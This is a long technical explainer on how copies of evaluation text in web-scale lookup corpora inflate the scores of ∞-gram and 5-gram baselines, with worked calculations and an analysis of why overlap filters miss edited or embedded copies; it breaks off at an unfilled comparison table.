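# Copies of test text in web-scale n-gram baselines

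## What a web-scale n-gram baseline is and how test text gets into it

An n-gram language model predicts the next word of a text by looking up the last few words in a large collection of text, counting which words followed them, and turning those counts into probabilities. The method is much older than neural language models, which learn their predictions by adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters. Researchers now run it on collections of trillions of words and use it as a baseline, a simple predictor whose score shows how much of a neural model's behaviour counting alone can explain. The comparison is misleading if the collection contains the text on which both models are scored, because the n-gram model can then look up the answer.

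### From counts to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the examples below treat every word as one token. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, so "sat on the" is a 3-gram. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the basic estimate as a ratio of two counts. For a context c and a candidate next token w:

P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

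An n-gram model uses only the last n − 1 tokens as its context. Take a collection of three sentences:

- the cat sat on the mat
- the dog sat on the rug
- a cat slept on the mat

A 2-gram model predicts the word after "on the" from "the" alone. "The" occurs five times and "mat" follows it twice, so "mat" gets a probability of 2/5. A 3-gram model uses both words. "On the" occurs three times and "mat" follows it twice, so the probability rises to 2/3.

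Longer contexts carry more information but occur less often. The phrase "my cat sat on the" does not occur in the three sentences, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. The usual remedy is backoff, which shortens the context until the counts are positive. In its common form, the model drops a word whenever the context followed by the candidate token has a count of zero, so different candidates can end up with contexts of different lengths. After "cat sat on the", "mat" gets a probability of 1. "Rug" never follows those four words, so the model drops "cat" and gives "rug" a probability of 1/2 based on "sat on the". Those two probabilities already add up to 1.5, so schemes such as Katz backoff discount the estimates to make the total one.

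Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, changed the stopping rule. Their ∞-gram model starts from the whole context, drops tokens from the front, and stops as soon as the remainder occurs anywhere in the collection, regardless of which token follows it. For "my cat sat on the", it stops at "cat sat on the", which occurs once, followed by "mat", so "mat" gets probability 1 and "rug" gets 0. The effective n is one plus the length of the longest context ending found, which is five here. It depends only on the context, so all candidate next tokens share one denominator. Exactly one token follows each occurrence of that ending (if the end of a document counts as a token), so the numerators add up to the denominator and the probabilities sum to one without discounting.

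An estimate is sparse when it gives probability 1 to a single token because no other token ever followed that context. The estimate for "My bird sat on the" is not sparse, because the longest ending found is "sat on the", and the model splits its probability evenly between "mat" and "rug". Sparse estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In one trillion-token collection, Liu and colleagues found the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" 42 times, with "Approach" next in every case. The ∞-gram model gives "Approach" a probability of 1 there, the same as it gives "mat" after a context that appeared only once.

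### Looking up a context of any length

Older n-gram models stored a table of every n-gram and its count. These tables grow almost exponentially with n. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, so a table for contexts of unlimited length is infeasible.

They used a suffix array instead. This is a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the string "aabaca" the list is 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Position 6 comes first because only "a" remains from that point, followed by position 1 with "aabaca". The four positions that begin with "a" are next to each other in the list, and the same is true of any longer string, so all its occurrences form one block. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries of its block by repeatedly halving the list, then takes the difference. Each search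 takes about forty steps for a trillion entries. The index needs seven bytes per token, including the text itself, or roughly 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and phrase length makes almost no difference.

Each entry in the block is a position, so the same search also returns the location of every match. Anyone who suspects that a confident prediction comes from a copy of the test text can open the matching document and read it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, describes OLMoTrace, a tool that uses the same kind of index to find the longest passages of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data.

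### Why researchers set it beside a neural model

A neural model learns representations that let it generalise to sequences absent from its training data, rather than storing a table of counts, so researchers have to measure how closely its predictions follow those counts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares neural probabilities with 1-gram to 5-gram probabilities calculated from counts in the models' own training data. It also cites earlier work on five training runs of a small GPT-2 model, whose predictions came to resemble the frequencies of single tokens first and those of longer n-grams later.

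*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) used simple rules that keep, ignore or average over individual tokens of the context to describe a neural model's predictions. On Wikipedia and a collection of simple short stories, at least one of these rules reproduced the model's top prediction for 68 to 79% of tokens, according to the summary in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. The procedure selects the best rule separately for each token, so the figure shows how much of the model's behaviour counting can describe, and a single counting rule fixed in advance would do worse.

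The ∞-gram model is also used as a baseline for new methods. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compares a new hierarchical n-gram model with raw counts, the ∞-gram model and several neural models. The new model beat every baseline except the large language models. If copied test text had inflated the ∞-gram model's results, the new model would have looked worse by comparison than it is.

Agreement, one of the two main scores in these comparisons, is the share of tokens to which the n-gram model gives a probability above 0.5. It slightly understates accuracy, since a token can be the most likely prediction with a probability of only 0.4. On human-written text, after removing suspected copies, Liu and colleagues measured 47% agreement for the ∞-gram model and 29% for a 5-gram model. Agreement was 75% for tokens with a sparse estimate, which made up more than half of the total.

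Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The ∞-gram model cannot sensibly have a perplexity of its own, because a single correct token with probability zero makes the score infinite for the whole text. Liu and colleagues therefore report perplexity only after interpolation, a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

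P(w | c) = λ · P∞(w | c) + (1 − λ) · Pneural(w | c)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. For example, λ could be 0.5 and the neural model could give "mat" a probability of 0.3 and "rug" 0.2 after "my cat sat on the". If the next word is "mat", the combined probability is 0.65 and the perplexity on that token falls from 3.3 to 1.5. If the next word is "rug", the combined probability is 0.1 and the perplexity rises from 5 to 10. Interpolation lowers overall perplexity only when the ∞-gram model is right often enough to outweigh its confident mistakes. Liu and colleagues used one weight for sparse estimates and another for the rest, and chose both to minimise perplexity on a validation set. With the largest model they tried, Llama-2 70B, interpolation lowered test perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20.

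### Three bodies of text

Every such comparison involves an evaluation text, on which researchers score both models; a lookup corpus, which supplies the n-gram model's counts; and the neural model's training data. Papers do not always distinguish the lookup corpus from training data, since it is what an n-gram model "trains" on. Liu and colleagues switch to the term "reference data" partway through their paper to avoid this confusion. The distinction matters because leakage, the presence of evaluation text in exact or altered form, can affect the lookup corpus, the neural training data or both. Leakage into the lookup corpus makes the baseline look better than it is, and leakage into the training data can do the same for the neural model.

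Three collections come up repeatedly. Common Crawl is a series of web crawls that began in 2008. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes it as the main source of training data for large language models. The Pile is an 825-gibibyte English corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources, including filtered Common Crawl pages, books, code, court opinions and Wikipedia. RedPajama is an open reconstruction of the training data of the first LLaMA model and holds 1.4 trillion tokens. Lookup corpora keep growing. Liu's dissertation describes a later index of 83 terabytes of text that includes the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. It becomes harder to find evaluation text that is not already in a corpus as the corpus covers more of the web.

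The same collection can be both the lookup corpus for an n-gram baseline and the training data for a neural model. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the Pile, so a researcher who counts n-grams in the Pile and scores GPT-J uses the Pile in both roles. The developers of GPT-2 and Llama-2 did not publish their training data, so a researcher can search the lookup corpus for leaked test text but cannot search the data those models were trained on.

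### How copies arise

The textbook rule is that the test set must not overlap with the training set. Jurafsky and Martin call such overlap "data contamination" and warn that it makes the test probabilities look too high. They also note that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences, since people keep inventing new ones. So a long passage of evaluation text is unlikely to appear in a lookup corpus by coincidence, and when one does appear, a person or program has usually copied it.

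Text is copied constantly on the web. Sites mirror one another, and one news agency story can run on many sites with a different headline and menu around it. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports a duplicate rate of 26% for documents in its Common Crawl text and 28% for those in OpenWebText2, a set of pages linked from Reddit. People also write some text for reuse, such as licences, legal notices and the standard wording of forum software. One stock instruction about choosing a forum occurs around 180,000 times in the Pile's Common Crawl data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues) reports a 61-word sentence that occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a cleaned web corpus. It also reports overlap with the training data for over 4% of the validation sets of standard datasets.

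Code is probably the worst case. Programmers fork projects by copying a whole repository and changing a few files, and each fork can enter a corpus as a separate set of documents. Liu and colleagues ran a filter that discards documents sharing too many n-grams with the evaluation text. It removed 5.3% of the GitHub documents in the Pile's training set, compared with 0.6% of all documents, and 2% of the GitHub documents in RedPajama, compared with 0.08% overall. The filter might remove a file because it was forked or because it consists mostly of a shared licence, so these figures do not show how much of the overlap comes from forking.

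Revision produces near-duplicates, which match the evaluation text except for small edits, formatting changes or added material. For example, an encyclopedia article changes between snapshots, or an author posts a second version of a paper. The Pile's collection of grant abstracts includes both original applications and renewals because its compilers judged that the wording differed enough. Combining corpora can also add copies of the evaluation text. The Pile and RedPajama both contain Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Exchange, so an article held out from the Pile can still be in RedPajama, perhaps in a later revision.

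Quotations are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues point out that an identical sentence in the lookup corpus may be leakage or a quotation of the kind that any new text would also contain.

When a corpus contains duplicates, a random split can put one copy of a document in the test set and another in the training set. Suppose a corpus holds two copies of a document and, in the same proportions as the Pile, 0.1% of documents are drawn at random for validation and another 0.1% for testing. If one copy lands in the validation set, the other has a chance of about 99.8% of landing in the training set. The Pile also repeats some sources to give them more weight, Wikipedia about three times over, so without a further step a held-out article would normally have had copies in the training set.

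Gao and colleagues also deleted from the training set anything that appeared verbatim in the held-out data. This removed exact copies but not near-duplicates. They didn't have enough memory to deduplicate the whole Pile, so they removed duplicates only within the Common Crawl text and OpenWebText2, and they warn that some documents may still be duplicated across the training, validation and test splits. EleutherAI's public leaderboard for the Pile therefore marks entries with "potential test-set overlap". The filter that Liu and colleagues later ran suggests that the warning was justified. It flagged about 1.3 million of the 211 million documents in the Pile's training set for heavy overlap with the validation and test sets, and roughly three quarters of the flagged documents were code from GitHub.

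## What one copy does to a count-based prediction

One copy of a test document in a corpus of several hundred billion tokens can determine an ∞-gram model's prediction for nearly every token of that document. The model bases each prediction only on the longest match to the context, and the copy becomes the longest match within a few words of the document's opening.

### An exact copy, token by token

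Suppose a test document begins "The harbour froze in March and the ferry stayed in port", and the lookup corpus contains one exact copy of the document. The table shows the ∞-gram model's predictions for the opening words, with and without the copy in the corpus. The counts are invented. Each probability is the ratio of counts for the correct next word.

| Next word | Context found, with the copy | Probability | Context found, without the copy | Probability |
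|---|---|---|---|---|
| froze | The harbour | 12/200,000 | The harbour | 11/199,999 |
| in | The harbour froze | 3/12 | The harbour froze | 2/11 |
| March | The harbour froze in | 1/3 | The harbour froze in | 0/2 |
| and | The harbour froze in March | 1/1 | froze in March | 4/40 |
| the | The harbour froze in March and | 1/1 | froze in March and | 1/4 |
| ferry | The harbour froze in March and the | 1/1 | froze in March and the | 0/1 |

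At first the copy only adds one to counts that come mostly from other texts. By "March" it is the only text with the right continuation, and one word later it is the only match. Every estimate from there on is sparse and correct. The count stays at one while the copy contains the whole context, because a longer phrase can't occur more often than a shorter phrase within it. The effective n therefore grows by one with each token until the copy ends, which Liu and colleagues point out is the fastest it can grow.

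The last row shows an error caused by sparse data. Without the copy, "froze in March and the" occurs only once, followed by a word other than "ferry", so the model gives "ferry" a probability of 0.

In ordinary prose, the count falls to one quickly as the n-gram gets longer. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) took 500 documents written after the Pile's collection date, cut each to 1,000 tokens and searched the Pile for every n-gram in them. They found that 98% of the 10-grams did not occur there. So if a corpus contains a copy of a new text, ten tokens are usually enough to identify it.

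They also calculated that, if nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of information, almost every run of 23 or more tokens should be absent from the Pile unless someone copied it. A rough calculation shows why the limit is near 23. At about 1.6 bits per token, there are some 160 billion possible 23-token sequences. Each further token triples that number, so the possible sequences soon far outnumber the 334 billion positions in the Pile where one could appear by chance.

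In the same study, copies raised the average match length substantially. For each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run ending there that also occurs in the Pile's training set. In the later documents, the mean was 4.74 tokens and the maximum 66. In documents from the Pile's own validation set, which nobody had filtered for this test, the mean was 29.94 and the maximum 1,000. For 2.4% of the validation documents, the training set contained all 1,000 tokens word for word. The match in such a document grows from 1 token to 1,000 and averages about 500, so these documents contribute about 12 tokens to the overall mean. The others still average about 18, probably because of partial copies. A quarter of all the validation documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training set. Some of the difference between the two sets may come from the kind of text, since the later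 documents were all Reddit posts and scientific papers, while the Pile also holds code and legal text.

Extra copies make almost no difference to an ∞-gram model. If the corpus has ten exact copies, the count falls to ten instead of one, and the correct next token still gets probability 1. Deduplicating the lookup corpus to one copy of each text therefore doesn't fix the problem, because only removing the last copy changes the prediction.

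A long match does not prove that a test document leaked. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token run from the Apache software licence about 45,000 times in the Pile. Any new program with that licence at the top will produce a long match and a string of confident, correct predictions. The ∞-gram model gives the same probability for the licence as for a document with a single copy, but the count is in the tens of thousands for the licence and one for the document.

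### Why a 5-gram model changes less

A 5-gram model predicts each token from only the previous four, and most runs of four tokens are common. Suppose "at the end of" occurs a million times in the corpus and is followed by "the" 400,000 times. One copy of a test document that contains "at the end of the" raises the probability of "the" from 0.4 to 0.4000006. If the document continues with a word that had never followed those four, the copy raises that word's probability from zero to about one in a million.

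The agreement score is even less sensitive, because it depends only on whether the probability is above 0.5. Suppose the context already occurs N times and the correct token follows it c times. One copy changes the score only if c/N is at most one half and (c + 1)/(N + 1) is more than one half, which requires N = 2c. So the correct token must have followed exactly half of the earlier occurrences, or the context must never have occurred.

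A copy of the test text probably affects predictions most where the context occurs nowhere else in the corpus. On the filtered Pile text that Liu and colleagues tested, over 90% of tokens had an effective n of at least 5, which means the four preceding tokens occurred somewhere in the corpus. For the remaining tokens, fewer than one in ten, a copy could be a 5-gram model's only evidence and would lead it to predict the correct token with high confidence.

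Older n-gram collections had further protection because their compilers discarded rare sequences. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced counts from about a trillion words of running text, but only for five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times. Such a table omits sequences that occur only in a single copy of an unusual passage. Jurafsky and Martin describe this kind of pruning as a common way to keep large models efficient. A suffix array keeps every sequence, including those that occur only once. An ∞-gram model needs these sequences to use rare long contexts, but they also allow one leaked document to supply its answers.

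Heavy repetition can still distort a 5-gram model. A notice that appears tens of thousands of times will dominate the counts for many of its four-word contexts, whatever the pruning threshold.

### Agreement on filtered text

Judging how much a copy inflates a score requires the score on text without copies. The best available reference is the Pile experiment by Liu and colleagues, who sampled 50 documents from each part of the validation set, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and looked up every context in 360 billion tokens of Pile training text from which they had removed suspected copies.

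The ∞-gram model reached 47% agreement, compared with 29% for the 5-gram model. Its effective n had a median of 7 and a mean of 9.1, so a typical prediction was based on a match of about six tokens. Agreement rose with the length of the match and exceeded 75% when the effective n was 16 or more. For sparse estimates, agreement was 75% overall and above 80% when the effective n was at least 14. The number of times the matched context occurred made little difference to agreement.

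Sparse estimates covered more than half of the tokens, so they account for more than 37 of the 47 percentage points of agreement. Agreement on all other tokens was therefore less than 20%. Even sparse estimates are wrong about one time in four on this text, but they are never wrong on an exact copy once that copy is the only match.

These figures give a simple estimate of the inflation. If a share s of the evaluation tokens comes from exact copies and the model predicts all of them correctly, then:

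agreement = 47% + 53% × s

Leaking 5% of the tokens raises agreement from 47% to just under 50%. Exact copies alone would raise it to 60% on similar text only if about a quarter of the tokens were leaked. The formula slightly overstates the effect because the model has to match a few tokens before it can follow each copy.

The 47% may include some leakage that the filter missed. A mean effective n of 9.1 implies a mean match of 8.1 tokens. This is far below the 29.94 that Merrill and colleagues found in unfiltered validation text, but above the 4.74 they found in later documents. The two groups used different tokenisers and mixtures of text, so the gap between 8.1 and 4.74 could have causes other than missed copies.

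### A copy with small edits

Many copies are near-duplicates, and an edit interrupts the match. Suppose the lookup corpus contains the test document with one token changed every 20 tokens. When the model reaches a changed token, the tokens just before it still match the copy, so the model gives probability 1 to the copy's token and probability 0 to the correct one.

The next context ends in the word that differs, which the copy does not contain at that point. The longest match therefore comes from elsewhere in the corpus, or is very short. As the two texts continue to agree after the edit, their match grows by one token at a time. The copy determines the prediction again once this match is longer than any match in other documents.

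About eight tokens is a reasonable guess for that delay. Matches in filtered Pile text are typically six tokens long, and by ten tokens almost every sequence in new text is unique. Each stretch of 20 tokens then consists of 1 edited token, 8 tokens of recovery and 11 tokens that the model copies. If the edited token is always wrong, the copied tokens are always right and the 8 in between reach the usual 47%, then:

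agreement = (0 + 8 × 0.47 + 11) / 20 ≈ 74%

So the baseline still scores 27 points above the reference level on a document with 5% of its tokens changed. This illustrative calculation assumes evenly spaced single-token replacements and the same recovery time after each. The 47% is probably too high for the recovery tokens, since agreement is lower when matches are short. At 30% for those tokens, the total would be 67%.

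The delay matters too. With the other assumptions unchanged, agreement would be 82% if the match resumed after 5 tokens and 63% if it took 12. The spacing of the edits has a larger effect:

| One edit every | Agreement, with 8 tokens of recovery |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 48% |
| 20 tokens | 74% |
| 50 tokens | 90% |
| 100 tokens | 95% |

Light revision of the copy, such as a corrected date or an occasional new spelling, leaves nearly all of the advantage. At one edit every ten tokens the advantage is almost gone, because the model follows the copy for one token and then assigns high probability to the wrong token at the next edit.

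Insertions and deletions have much the same effect as replacements. If the test document has an extra word, the model mispredicts that word and takes some tokens to recover. If a word is missing, the model predicts the missing word instead of the one that follows. A changed header or menu affects only the predictions for that section and a few tokens after it, and the model can then copy the article below without interruption. An overlap filter like the one Liu and colleagues ran on the Pile can miss a document with an edit every 20 tokens, even though the copy still greatly improves the baseline's predictions.

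### The effect on perplexity

Agreement counts every correct prediction equally, however hard the token was. Copies lower perplexity most on tokens the neural model predicts badly, because the improvement depends on how much probability the correct token gains.

Take a neural model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. Suppose 5% of the evaluation tokens are leaked, and the interpolation puts a weight of 0.8 on the ∞-gram model for those tokens and none on it elsewhere. On a leaked token the combined probability is:

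0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The average negative log-probability over the whole text is then 0.95 × 2.303 + 0.05 × 0.198, or about 2.197, which gives a perplexity of 9.0. A leak of one token in twenty therefore lowers perplexity by 10% but adds fewer than three points to agreement.

The neural probability on the leaked tokens largely determines the size of the drop. In general, the perplexity of the whole text changes by this factor:

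(neural probability / combined probability)^(share of leaked tokens)

In the example this is (0.1/0.82)^0.05, or 0.90. If the neural model gave the leaked tokens a probability of 0.9, the combined probability would be 0.98 and perplexity would fall by less than half a percent. At a neural probability of 0.01, perplexity would fall by about 20%. A copy therefore makes the most difference on names, figures and unusual phrases, because it contains all of them and they are hard for a neural model to predict.

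On clean text, an ∞-gram model has a smaller advantage on tokens to which a neural model gives low probability. Liu and colleagues sorted the tokens of their filtered sample by the probability that Llama-2 gave them. Among the tokens with the lowest probabilities, the ∞-gram model predicted the actual token in more than 20% of cases, and in as many as 50% where its estimate was sparse. They took this to mean that the two models complement each other, which is probably right. But in a leaked passage, the ∞-gram model predicts nearly 100% of these tokens correctly, and they are the ones where a correct prediction lowers perplexity most.

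Small leaks can therefore produce gains large enough to report. Liu and colleagues express improvement as the share of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1 that a method closes. By that measure, the fall from 10 to 9.0 is an 11% improvement, close to the 12% they published for Llama-2 70B with the Pile as lookup corpus. They had filtered that corpus, so the similarity is not evidence that copies caused their gain. But an unfiltered comparison with a gain of this size needs a check for leakage before anyone credits the counting method.

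An experiment with a related model, the kNN-LM, shows how much a perplexity gain can depend on verbatim overlap. The kNN-LM combines a neural model's prediction with the tokens that followed similar contexts in a stored text, judging similarity by the neural model's internal representations. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) describes a test in which researchers removed from the store every n-gram of eight or more tokens that also appeared in the evaluation data, along with the surrounding tokens. They concluded that most of the model's improvement on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, came from contexts with overlapping n-grams. Not all of this overlap was leakage, because encyclopedia articles reuse many phrases legitimately. Still, the kNN-LM depended on repeated wording for most of its gain even though it can also match contexts by meaning, whereas an ∞-gram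 model can match only exact wording.

### How leakage distorts the interpolation weight

The perplexity example gave the ∞-gram model weight only on leaked tokens. A real system cannot do that, because it cannot identify them. Liu and colleagues apply one weight to all sparse estimates, right or wrong. With a weight of 0.8, a wrong sparse estimate cuts the correct token's probability to a fifth of what the neural model gave it. The best weight balances these losses against the gains from correct estimates.

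Let a be the accuracy of the sparse estimates, meaning the share that give probability 1 to the correct token. Let q be the neural model's probability for that token, and suppose it is the same each time. When a sparse estimate is wrong, the neural model gives the actual token some probability r. With a weight of λ, the average log-probability per sparse token is:

a · ln(λ + (1 − λ)q) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − λ)r)

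Perplexity is lowest where this average is highest. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives:

a(1 − q) / (λ + (1 − λ)q) = (1 − a) / (1 − λ)

The probability r has dropped out, because it only adds a constant to the average. Solving for λ gives the best weight:

λ* = (a − q) / (1 − q)

When q is small, λ* is close to a. Sparse estimates that are right 75% of the time should get a weight of about 0.75 if the neural model gives the answer a probability near zero, and 0.72 if it gives the answer a probability of 0.1. If q is as high as a, the best weight is zero. With weight λ*, the interpolation gives the predicted token a combined probability of exactly a, so the combined model's confidence matches the accuracy of the sparse estimates.

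Researchers choose the weight on validation text, and copies of that text in the lookup corpus raise the accuracy a. Suppose 5% of the validation tokens are leaked. All of the leaked tokens have sparse estimates, as do about half of the clean ones, so copies account for nearly 10% of the sparse estimates. This raises a from 75% to about 77%, and for q = 0.1 the best weight rises from 0.72 to 0.75. The higher weight does almost no harm on clean text.

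If a heavier leak covers 43% of the validation tokens, copies make up 60% of the sparse estimates, and the accuracy of those estimates reaches 90%. If the neural model is fairly good on these tokens, with q = 0.6, the tuned weight is 0.75, twice the 0.375 that would be best for clean text. On clean tokens with sparse estimates, a weight of 0.375 would have lowered perplexity by 5% compared with the neural model alone, but the tuned weight raises it by 4%. A researcher who scored only leaked text would miss this, because a high weight suits a test set with as many copies as the validation set.

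Chen and Goodman described the extreme case long before web-scale corpora, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. They compared methods that interpolate long-context counts with shorter-context ones, and they require the data used to set the weights to be separate from the data that supplies the counts. If the two are the same, they note, the optimal result comes from setting every weight to one. The formula above gives the same result, since λ* is 1 for any q below 1 when a is 1. The model then ignores the shorter contexts, so on new text a single zero probability estimated from sparse counts makes perplexity infinite.

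*Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* also reports a milder version of the problem, which arose without copying. It compares two methods that differed only in the data used to set their weights. One used a separate held-out text. The other removed one word at a time from the training data and set its weights by predicting the missing words, and it did significantly worse. The paper attributes this to the "clumpy" nature of language: a word taken from the middle of the training data has more in common with the surrounding training data than a word from an outside text does. The second method's weights therefore suited text that was too much like the training data.

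Finer weighting schemes can make a small leak more harmful. With a single weight for all sparse estimates, the clean ones dilute the effect of the copies. If contexts with an effective n above 50 have their own weight, most of the validation tokens in that group may come from copies. If the estimates there were 98% accurate, the weight would be about 0.98 for q = 0.1, and a wrong estimate would divide the neural probability by 45. Liu and colleagues also tried setting the weight for each token with a random forest (a learned combination of many decision trees), based on the lengths and counts of the matching context endings. Such a model would learn from leaked examples in its data that a long match with a count of one is nearly always right.

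The lookup corpus therefore needs to be filtered against the tuning text as well as the test text. Liu and colleagues filtered theirs against both the validation and test sets of the Pile, so only copies the filter missed could have biased the weights.

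## Finding the copies, and what overlap filters miss

To find copies of the evaluation text, a program flags documents in the lookup corpus that share enough text with it. Most methods compare n-grams or short strings, but they measure overlap differently. Some measure how much of a corpus document also appears in the evaluation text, and others measure how much of the evaluation text appears in the corpus. This choice largely determines which copies a method misses.

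### Searching for exact strings

The most direct method is to look up pieces of the evaluation text in an index of the corpus. A researcher with an ∞-gram model already has such an index, and a long, steady rise in effective n marks a possible copy without any extra search. Liu and colleagues report that scoring consecutive tokens against the Pile takes about 12 milliseconds per token, so scoring their sample of roughly 1.1 million tokens would take under four hours. Building the index takes longer. For RedPajama, it took two days on a machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory.

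*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the storage with an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. The index stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and one in every 32 entries of the suffix array, and the program reconstructs the missing entries during a search. The index is 44% of the size of the text, or about 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix array index. One machine indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days. However, counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string takes up to 25 seconds, compared with milliseconds for a suffix array.

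To check a test question, Xu and colleagues cut it into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and calculate the share that occurs anywhere in the corpus. They call a question "dirty" if the share is at least 80%, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "clean" below that. In their sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, 13% were dirty in the Pile and 28% in DCLM-baseline, a larger and more recent web corpus.

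The share is a fraction of the question's own strings, so other text on the same web page doesn't affect it. But the search is exact and case-sensitive, so one changed capital letter or a different kind of dash stops every string that contains it from matching.

### The Big Friendly Filter

Liu and colleagues used the Big Friendly Filter, which Dirk Groeneveld released in 2023. It indexes the evaluation text instead of the corpus, in three steps:

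1. Cut the evaluation text into overlapping 13-grams and store them in a Bloom filter.
2. Cut each corpus document into 13-grams and look them up.
3. Discard the document if at least 80% of its 13-grams are in the filter.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, which turn text into seemingly random numbers. Each number gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up an n-gram, the program checks the positions its hash functions give. If any of those bits is 0, the n-gram is certainly absent. If all are 1, it is probably present, but other n-grams may have set those bits. With ten bits per n-gram and seven hash functions, about 0.8% of absent n-grams wrongly appear to be present.

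The program reads the corpus only once, and a Bloom filter of that kind needs less than a gigabyte of memory because the Pile's validation and test sets contain roughly 700 million tokens.

Liu and colleagues kept the default settings of 13-grams and 80%, and removed whole documents instead of single paragraphs. They lowercased the Pile's training text to find more matches, but don't mention doing this for RedPajama.

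### MinHash and Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity compares two whole documents by dividing the number of n-grams they share by the number found in either. Calculating it exactly for every pair would be very slow, so programs usually estimate it with MinHash.

A hash function gives every n-gram a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Across the two documents, every distinct n-gram is equally likely to have the smallest number. Both documents keep that number only if they share that n-gram, so the probability that their smallest numbers match equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 128 hash functions and estimates the similarity as the share of matches. For a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 128), or about 0.035.

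Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, rejected MinHash because it would require comparing every training text with every evaluation text. Programs can avoid most of these comparisons by splitting each document's list of 128 numbers into bands and comparing only documents that agree on at least one whole band. With 16 bands of 8 numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 95% chance of being compared, and a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has a 6% chance. The shortcut therefore adds some misses, even among pairs above the threshold.

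### Matching a paragraph or a single 13-gram

Magnusson and colleagues also use a Bloom filter for Paloma, their benchmark for measuring perplexity on 546 kinds of text, but they store whole paragraphs, meaning any text between two line breaks. They remove a document if even one paragraph matches. They ignore paragraphs of fewer than 13 words and those made up only of punctuation, spaces and emoji, since these can match by coincidence.

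The computation required grows with the combined size of the two bodies of text, as with the Big Friendly Filter. Paragraph matching can find a copied passage in an otherwise unrelated page, but a single edit to a paragraph prevents it from matching. It also depends on line breaks, which work differently in poetry and code. Magnusson and colleagues did not filter for their code evaluation sets because code consists mostly of short lines that often recur. That is a serious gap for an n-gram baseline, since GitHub supplied most of the documents that Liu and colleagues removed from the Pile.

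The Paloma filter removed 2.75% of documents from the Pile, 0.099% from RedPajama and 0.010% from C4. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the Pile's rate is higher because its compilers repeated some sources on purpose. These rates can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who filtered against different evaluation text.

The strictest common rule flags any document that shares even one 13-gram with the test text. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 686,000 machine-written textbooks and removed 579, which held about 0.07% of the tokens. The removed books averaged about 40,000 tokens, and a single shared run of 13 words was enough to remove one. Tao and colleagues call their counts upper bounds on true leakage because even a partial overlap triggers the rule.

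A small Bloom filter does not suit this rule because, with a 0.8% error rate, almost every document of 1,000 n-grams would produce at least one false match. Using 30 bits per n-gram and a suitable number of hash functions would lower the risk to about one such document in 2,000.

### Why edited and embedded copies pass

In the earlier example, the copy has one token replaced every 20 tokens. A 13-gram in the copy matches the original only if it contains no replaced token. Of every 20 consecutive 13-grams, 13 contain a replaced token, so only 7, or 35%, match the original. That is well below the Big Friendly Filter's 80% threshold, so the filter misses the copy.

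In general, with one edit every d tokens, the surviving share is:

s = (d − 13) / d

A copy keeps at least 80% of its 13-grams only when its edits are at least 65 tokens apart. With an edit every 50 tokens, it keeps 74% and passes the filter, although by the earlier estimate the ∞-gram model would still predict about 90% of its tokens correctly.

Jaccard similarity is even more sensitive to edits because the changed n-grams of both documents count in the denominator. For two documents of equal length that share a proportion s of their n-grams:

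J = s / (2 − s)

If a copy has one edit every 20 tokens, 35% of its 13-grams still match the original, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.35/1.65, or about 0.21. To reach 0.8, 8/9 of the 13-grams must match, so the edits must be at least 117 tokens apart.

Evenly spaced edits break the most n-grams for a given number of edits. If each token instead has an independent 5% chance of replacement, about 51% of the 13-grams survive (0.95^13), so the 80% rule misses that copy too. The filter would catch a typical copy only if the random edits were at least about 59 tokens apart on average.

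Added text also hides copies. A 300-token test passage contains 288 13-grams. On a 10,000-token page that includes the whole passage, these are 2.9% of the page's 9,988 13-grams. For the passage to make up 80% of the 13-grams, the page could be no longer than 372 tokens, so a menu and a few comments totalling 73 tokens would hide it. A complete 1,000-token article passes the filter if the page has about 250 tokens of other text, as many web pages do.

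The table shows the result of applying each method to both examples, assuming that a 50-character string covers about 11 tokens of English and that the surrounding page shares no other n-grams with the evaluation text.

| Method | Copy with an edit every 20 tokens | 300-token passage in a 10,000-token page |
|---|---|---|
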